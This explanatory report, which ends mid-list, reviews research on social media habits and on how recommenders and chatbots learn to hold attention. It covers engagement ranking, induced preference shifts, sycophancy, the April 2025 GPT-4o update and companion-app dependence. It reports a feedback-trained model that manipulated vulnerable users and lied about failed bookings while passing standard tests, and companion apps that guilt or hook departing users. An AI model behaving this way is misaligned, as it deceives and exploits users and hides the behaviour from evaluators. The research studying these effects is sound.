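People feel slightly better when they stay off social media, as we might expect if much of their use is unwanted. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off their platform for six weeks, while the rest could earn $25 by staying off for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

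Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined index, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the study's own test after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they examined. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect, 0.111 standard deviations, among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

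These experiments mostly measured the effects of switching apps rather than changing habits. People moved about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, to other apps on their phones. Someone who replaces Instagram with TikTok might feel much the same, and might be just as annoyed at being on their phone late at night.

Mood is also a poor measure of whether people wanted to do something. The bonus in the 2020 experiment improved concentration and reduced distraction but did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Similarly, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that two weeks without AI assistants made ChatGPT users less lonely but did not significantly change their mood.

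Critics of the claim that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health often cite small effects like these. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that such trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, usually after years of use, whereas the claim is about a whole generation joining and staying for years. A teenager who quits alone still has friends who arrange their social lives online, so quitting can bring exclusion as well as relief. The small effects are therefore weak evidence against a large effect of mass use, but they are not evidence for one either. To measure the effect of mass use, Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups.

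### Is it addiction?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that many people are addicted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. But their participants also reported falling short of their own wishes on exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement, and saving too little for retirement is not diagnosed as a disorder.

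Anderson and Wood, whose work on posting habits appeared earlier, made this case in 2025. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025) reports that in their survey of 380 American Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage this mismatch. They found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that used "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". In another group of 824 users, they asked some to think of their Instagram use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of their use, and blamed both themselves and the platform more for it, than the others did. If most heavy use is habit, calling it addiction could make it harder to change, because people who feel helpless may not try simple measures that weaken habits, such as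 turning off notifications or leaving the phone in another room.

This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people call themselves addicted. It is a weaker objection to the experiment with limits, because those participants paid for a tool and kept using it for weeks. (The news might have convinced them that they needed it, but the experiment took place before the period that Anderson and Wood searched.) Some people also use the label more carefully. *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction* reports interviews with young people in south-eastern Spain, in which only those at medium or high risk of problematic smartphone use applied the language of addiction to themselves. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), Natalia Martín-María considers the main limitation of Anderson and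 Wood's first survey to be its participants' average age of 44, and says she would repeat it with people aged 12 to 30.

Clinicians have no agreed test for whether heavy use goes against a person's own wishes. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harm. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, recognises gaming disorder. Neither manual includes social media addiction. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, but that finding did not change either manual.

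Esther Rincón, another psychologist whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, says that clinicians diagnosing an addiction, mainly to substances, look for three things:

- **Tolerance:** the person needs more and more time online to get the same relief.
- **Withdrawal:** the person becomes restless or irritable when they can't get online.
- **Negative consequences:** the person loses sleep, neglects work or quarrels with family, and carries on anyway.

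By this standard, someone who scrolls in bed every night has a habit. It starts to look like an addiction if a night without the phone leaves them agitated. Rincón reports very serious cases in clinics, including children who fail at school. But patients rarely come in complaining about Instagram. They usually have another condition, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction, which makes it hard to tell whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom.

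Without a diagnosis, researchers rely on questionnaires. *Maladaptive personality traits and their relations with online behavior* describes an Instagram version of a common one. Its six items, each scored from 1 to 5, cover tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, relapse, use to change one's mood, and salience (how far the app dominates a person's thoughts). The number of people counted as addicted depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. In the 2020 experiment's opening survey, nine questions covered the more severe signs. On average, 11% of participants reported any given sign often or always, but 41% reported at least one that often. Requiring several signs at once would have given a much smaller figure.

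### Why the estimates run from 2% to 89%

| Test | Share of users | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Say they use their phone too much (2020) | 57% | About 20% of phone time, averaged over everyone |
| Set a binding limit when guided through it (2020) | 89% | 16% observed, 31% in the model |
| Would pay to remove the platform for everyone (2023) | 60% TikTok, 46% Instagram | Not measured |
| Call themselves addicted to Instagram (2025) | 18% | Not measured |
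| Show symptoms of possible addiction (2025) | 2% | Not measured |

The 20% figure combines the 57% of survey respondents who said they used their phones too much with the 34% by which they wanted, on average, to cut their use. The deactivation trials don't appear because a change in average mood can't be converted into a share of users or minutes.

The figures vary partly because the studies had different participants, whose average age was 34 in the 2020 experiment, about 21 in the student experiments and 44 in the Instagram survey. But most of the variation comes from differences in what each test counts. A woman who wants to cut her evening use by fifteen minutes counts toward the 57% and the 89%. She doesn't count toward the 60% if she would miss the app if it disappeared for everyone, or toward the 2% if she sleeps and works normally. A student who uses TikTok exactly as much as he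 plans to, but only because his friends are there, would count toward the 60% and none of the other figures.

The experiment with limits comes closest to measuring use beyond what people would choose on reflection, because it compares their plans with their behaviour. It suggests that most users exceed what they would choose by at least a little, that unwanted use is between a sixth and a third of the total, and that a minority of users account for much of it. The 2% figure is a better guide to how many adults might need treatment. Neither result can safely be applied to teenagers, whom both studies left out, or to today's short-video feeds, which have spread widely since 2020. Allcott and colleagues think young people may have larger self-control problems and may also gain more from being online.

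## How does an AI system learn to hold attention when nobody tells it to?

Software can learn to keep people on an app longer than they would like even if no engineer asks for that. Engineers choose a measure of success, such as clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it.

### How a feed comes to favour arguments

Most feeds use a weighted score like the one shown earlier for the video app. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, believes this is true of almost all platforms with personalised recommendations, including YouTube, Netflix and Amazon.

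When Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in March 2023, one file gave the weights. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like counted for half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. For a provocative opinion about parking charges, the chances are 4%, 2% and 3%. Measured in retweets, the scores are:

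Photo = 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.245

Opinion = 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85

The opinion scores more than three times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. People often reply to things that annoy them, so deciding that replies were valuable was enough to make Twitter show users more arguments, even if nobody there intended it.

Users could push back, since a predicted click on "not interested in this tweet" also had a high weight, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out. But users have to stop to give that feedback, whereas they can linger on a tweet for two minutes, another action that Twitter predicted, without deciding to.

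X published code for a newer feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports. A model based on xAI's language model Grok now makes the predictions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the release leaves out the training data and the final model. Outsiders can therefore see that the feed adds up predicted actions, but not what the model has learned about which posts lead to those actions.

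### What users say about the result

Kleinberg and colleagues showed in theory that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. The best test of this on a real feed is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, shuffled together, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

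The tweets selected by the ranking expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.27. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that people come back to a platform that cheers them up. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

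Overall, people said they wanted the tweets ranked by engagement slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political tweets, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that used people's answers instead, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted from the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the improvement came mostly from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and attacks on those opponents remained about as common. Even on reflection, people may want to read such attacks. Or the pool may have offered too little choice, since Twitter's ranking had already picked about half the tweets in it. The participants were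 also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

### When it pays to change the user

The audit relied on what people wanted that month, but a feed might also change what they want over time. It can also change who is in its audience without changing anyone's mind. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender's predictions can improve when it drives some people away. For example, inflammatory news can put off moderate readers, leaving an audience with more uniform tastes.

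Suppose a system can show a user one of two items in every session. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5 each time. Item B starts at 0.4, but the user acquires a taste for it, so the probability rises by 0.1 a session until it reaches 0.9. The expected number of clicks adds up as follows:

| Sessions so far | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
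| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A short-sighted system, which counts only the current session, picks A. A system that looks four or more sessions ahead picks B and so produces an induced preference shift, though its instructions mention only clicks. The table can't show whether the shift is good for the user, because the click rates could be identical whether B is jazz, which takes some getting used to, or conspiracy videos.

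### Russell's argument about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media already works this way. The best-known version of his argument is in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* (quoted in zdgroff, 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). Russell writes that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then offer them items they are likely to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he argues, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme even though it has no political aim.

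To see why predictability pays, imagine someone who wants sport on half of all evenings and cooking on the rest, with nothing to indicate which. The best guess earns a click half the time. If the same person comes to want sport on nine evenings in ten, a feed that always offers sport earns a click 90% of the time. (Predictability alone isn't enough, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the platform. The gain comes from people who click reliably.)

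The book presents this as a description of existing platforms and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell (2023) was more careful in his evidence to the US Senate, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He said that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders manipulate users in this way, and he relied on common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability. He also said that nobody outside the companies can run the large experiments needed to check, because the companies keep their systems secret.

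Commenters in the online discussion that zdgroff started accepted the logic but questioned whether it describes current systems. Human behaviour is noisy and hard to shift, so a system might gain far more by matching people's existing tastes. One commenter offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds. Extreme posts get clicks straight away, so a system would show them even if they never changed anybody. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter proposed letting an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on now and a less clickable item that makes those who do click more extreme. This is close to the choice between A and B.

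### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) gave recommenders such a choice, using simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user values items more the closer they are to it. Tastes drift toward whatever the user expects the feed to keep offering. The researchers made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could score higher with users whose tastes had moved there.

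They trained three recommenders. One was short-sighted, one was far-sighted, and the third was far-sighted but penalised for moving people away from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the chosen items by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

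The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items its users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them at the start. It also drew users toward one small region of the circle, though this is weak evidence of convergence because the researchers started everyone with similar tastes. The penalty prevented most of the damage but reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%.

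The researchers deliberately set up conditions in which a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. Their results show that a recommender that plans for the long term can find and use such an opportunity, but they don't show that real platforms provide one. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Later tests have only partly filled this gap. The Twitter audit measured how people reacted to individual tweets, not whether their tastes changed. Milli and colleagues also discuss a 2023 experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps within three months. This result counts against a large, quick effect on hostility, but leaves open whether people's clicks became easier to predict.

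Measuring such a shift also requires a baseline, but it is hard to say what someone would have wanted without the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and even answering questions about what they want. If so, nobody has untouched preferences that researchers could compare with the altered ones. Carroll and colleagues used the random feed as a stand-in, and admit it would penalise some harmless changes.

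### Systems that look only one step ahead

Many recommenders in use predict only the next click or the next few minutes of viewing. Such a system would pick A and never learn what B can do, which is a good reason to doubt that every feed plans to reshape its users. That reason has become weaker over time. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend toward training recommenders on long-term engagement, with prominent work at YouTube and Meta, and Facebook has tried a similar method for deciding when to send notifications.

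Retraining can also produce much the same result without planning. Suppose a short-sighted system occasionally shows a random item to collect data, and happens to show someone B twice, which raises the chance of a click on B to 0.6. When engineers retrain the system on the new data, B looks better than A, so the system shows B again and further strengthens the person's taste for it.

Selection between systems can do this more reliably. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of short-sighted learners side by side. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best and made small random changes to the settings. In one test, each learner played a game against its future self, in which cooperating lowered its reward now and raised it later. A learner that counts only present reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it didn't. With selection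 added, learners sometimes cooperated, because those that happened to do so had higher scores when the researchers compared them.

The same selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated news feed. The researchers had designed the simulation so that interests could change, and selection increased that drift. They also tried moving learners between groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed.

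Companies do something similar when they run two versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one that people use more. Neither version needs to be designed to account for later sessions. If one happens to favour A and the other B, the first gets more clicks in a two-session trial (1.0 to 0.9), but the second gets more in a ten-session trial (7.5 to 5). A longer trial is better at catching features that people tire of, but it also gives a company more opportunity to unknowingly select a version that changes its users.

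### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

Chatbots can acquire similar habits through training on approval. A model writes replies, people or other software rate them, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 70% of replies that praise their business plan and 60% of replies that point out its flaws. Training will then favour praise whether or not the plan is any good, a tendency known as sycophancy.

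A language model may learn to hold attention through imitation as well as approval. It first learns by imitating human writing, and Russell points out that people write with goals of their own, like a journalist who wants to keep readers' attention. A model that imitates them may learn to write as if it shared those goals. Researchers have not settled how much sycophancy comes from imitation and how much from approval.

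Approval from users differs from approval by paid raters because a model usually has no information about the rater but can learn a good deal about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

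When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it reported that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic. Only 2% of users would reward a harmful reply, and their background information suggested, for instance, that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the vulnerable users' descriptions did not mention gullibility. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

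The problem was hard to fix. Adding examples of safe behaviour barely changed how the model acted in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

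The therapy conversations lasted for a single exchange, so the model had no later session to plan for. It learned to exploit weaknesses that some users already had, which a system can do just as easily without planning ahead. The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if only a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. That seems likely, but nobody knows how large the fraction is, or whether a company's other safeguards would catch the problem.

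### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI provided a real example when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days the company began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

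OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

The checks before release also depended heavily on approval. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

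This is the company's own early assessment, and it made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, the case shows that training on user approval can teach a model to flatter, and that judging the model by approval can then make the flattery look like an improvement to the company.

### Are chatbots getting worse?

Two surveys of the models on the market seem to disagree. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year.

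Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for a rise in sycophancy and found none. For an experiment on how AI advice affects decisions, they had written two opening messages for each of 30 choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The user leaned one way in the first message and the opposite way in the second. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and measured how far the replies sided with the user. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

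Both findings can be true because a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, and can agree without being warm. It can joke and say how much it enjoys the conversation while advising someone not to put their savings into one company's shares, or it can endorse that bad plan in two dry sentences. If models become chattier and more personal but raise the same mix of arguments, relationship-seeking will increase and sycophancy will stay the same. The prompts also differed, and practical questions about money may leave less room for a chatbot to act like a friend. Sycophancy can also be high without rising, and the models in the second survey did favour the user's side.

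Market pressure might also affect the two traits differently. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. This suggests that companies have little to gain from more flattery when people want help with a decision. Warmth is easier to overdo because it makes a good first impression. Kirk and colleagues found in a month-long trial that its appeal faded with use, so a company that trains its model on ratings of short conversations will overestimate how much people want it.

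Both surveys used standard prompts and averaged over the replies, so they are a reasonable guide to how chatbots respond to a typical stranger. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained would probably have looked normal in either survey, because it gave harmful replies only to 2% of its users.

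## Do chatbots and AI companions make people dependent?

People depend on many things without harm, such as a calendar or a good dentist. Dependence on a chatbot would be a problem if someone kept returning while enjoying it less, became distressed when they couldn't use it, or let it displace sleep, work or friends. Scrolling can cause the same problems, but chatbot users can also become attached to a particular character. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may notice a change in its manner within a few messages, and may grieve over it, whereas viewers would hardly notice if a video app swapped tonight's clips for others just as good.

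De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes people's bonds with AI companions using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the tie between infants and their carers. People who are attached to someone try to stay close to them, are distressed by separation, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from the bond to go off and do other things. The last of these is a benefit, so attachment alone doesn't show harm. In one study that De Freitas cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

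A chat also keeps the stopping points that infinite scroll removes. After each reply, nothing happens until the user writes something, which takes more effort than a swipe. A chatbot can use social means to keep the user talking, such as asking a question, bringing up yesterday's worry or acting hurt when the user wants to leave. De Freitas argues that a show of distress draws on people's urge to look after others. For the user, leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

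Some of the bond may come from the user's own expectations. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 existing users of AI companions to chat with a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, their views of the chatbot moved toward their views of their own companions.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The most informative trials come from Kirk and colleagues, who also ran the survey of 100 models described earlier. Between April and June 2025 they studied 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single chat and answered more questions about a month later.

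Within each group, the researchers randomly gave people one of five versions of the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user's life. The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, which they trained on pairs of warm and distant replies. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with negative values making the model colder and positive values warmer. Unlike a written instruction, this setting held even when someone asked the model to behave differently.

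The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones among people who chatted for a month. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
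| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only before and after |

People liked the warm versions less as the weeks passed but became sadder about parting from them, much as people can keep wanting something they no longer like. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose both the model and a task that paid £12 an hour, so it is hard to tell whether a bond grew steadily or people were reacting to the ending. The difference between warm and cold versions is safer evidence, because people in every condition faced the same ending.

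Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version overdone. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28, so it was already closer to the peak than to the neutral setting.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. In 23% of them, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. However, about a quarter of people would have landed in this group if both measures had moved up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. When people also talked about their feelings, one extra person in 11 showed it.

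At the end of the month, participants could spend a little more time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single chat. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month of chats or the single chat, so other differences between the groups might explain some of the gap. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

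The warm versions lifted people's mood during a chat, by an amount that shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others), which might have improved if the warm versions had been meeting a real need. People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-chat group suggests that this difference arose because the political chats helped a little, not because the emotional ones did harm.

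Memory, the most obvious form of personalisation, had surprisingly little effect. Half the participants had a model that received summaries of their earlier chats. They clearly noticed, but it had no significant effect on how much they liked the model or on their health. Participants could even mistake warmth for memory, since those whose model remembered nothing still rated the warm versions as more personalised.

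The trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. The steered model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced. People may therefore have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

### Staying after the goodbye

Users often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives the software a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some sets of the longest conversations.

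They then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. After 200 such farewells on each app, two of the researchers judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is the paper's headline figure of 37%. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

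The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion pleaded that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out holding the user back. The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. A company might have instructed its model to write them, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction or from training on users' ratings. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them.

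De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
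|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold rise in engagement. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone stayed after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

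The hint at "one more thing" worked by making people curious, while the other replies tended to make them angry, which led them to send a few more messages without staying much longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. People repeated that they wanted to leave in three-quarters of them and replied politely in 43%. Others were less gentle, including one person who told the pleading companion, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

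The absence of guilt counts against the idea that companions keep people talking by appearing to need them. But these participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached. Nobody has tested this on long-standing users. In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so that tactic, at least, doesn't depend on a bond.

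Companies might have little reason to give up the curiosity hook. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the app that had produced it. Pleading and physical restraint made people much more inclined to stop using the app. People also recognised the curiosity hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more likely to want to quit.

### Replika against word games

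A reply that delays someone's exit by a minute may not bring them back the next day. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested whether people would return to Replika, one of the apps in the audit. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the trial.

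The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept playing the word games or using Replika. In each group, 65 people replied. In the games group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial and 26 were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using it and six were still doing so. By this measure, the games were much more habit-forming.

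This is good evidence that a companion app doesn't hook most people who try it, but weaker evidence about the people most likely to become dependent. Guingrich and Graziano recruited people who had agreed to a study, not people looking for a companion, and many may have had no use for one. Continuing to use an app is also different from being dependent on it, since someone can do a crossword every morning for forty years and be glad of it. And a sample of 65 people could easily miss a rare problem. If one user in 50 became dependent, a group that size would have a 27% chance of including no such person (0.98⁶⁵).

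Within the Replika group, people who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger, usually positive, effects on their relationships. The researchers found no evidence that social effects were larger among vulnerable participants, such as those with low self-esteem or mental health problems. These comparisons involved only 78 people, and the social effects were the participants' own impressions.

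### Heavier use and loneliness

A larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI produced a more worrying result, although that result didn't come from the randomised comparison. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

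People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier, with neither causing the other. Guingrich and Graziano also note that the associations were small.

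Loneliness fell slightly on average across the trial, and so did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users became less lonely during two weeks without AI assistants. This is a better reason to suspect that use can increase loneliness, because the experiment changed what people did instead of only observing it.

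In the randomised ChatGPT trial, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. However, the voices themselves made people chat longer, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen compared with a typical person who spoke for six minutes, so the comparison may make voice look safer than it is.

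The topic of conversation also affected dependence, though the results seem to conflict. In the British trials, talking about feelings made people rely on the model more than talking about politics did. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. Both results could hold, because the comparison groups differed. People who choose their own topic can discuss what is on their mind, whereas a set question about gratitude may feel like a chore. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics, which suggests that people can come to depend on a chatbot without treating it as a friend.

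### People who say they are addicted

Trials of ordinary adults include few people with severe problems, so researchers have looked for them online. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They attribute the attraction to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with almost no effort. Where possible, they sorted the posts and comments into three types of addiction.

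- **Escapist roleplay (125 accounts):** people become absorbed in stories and characters that they create with the chatbot. Some had already struggled with compulsive daydreaming, and the chatbot made the daydreams more vivid.
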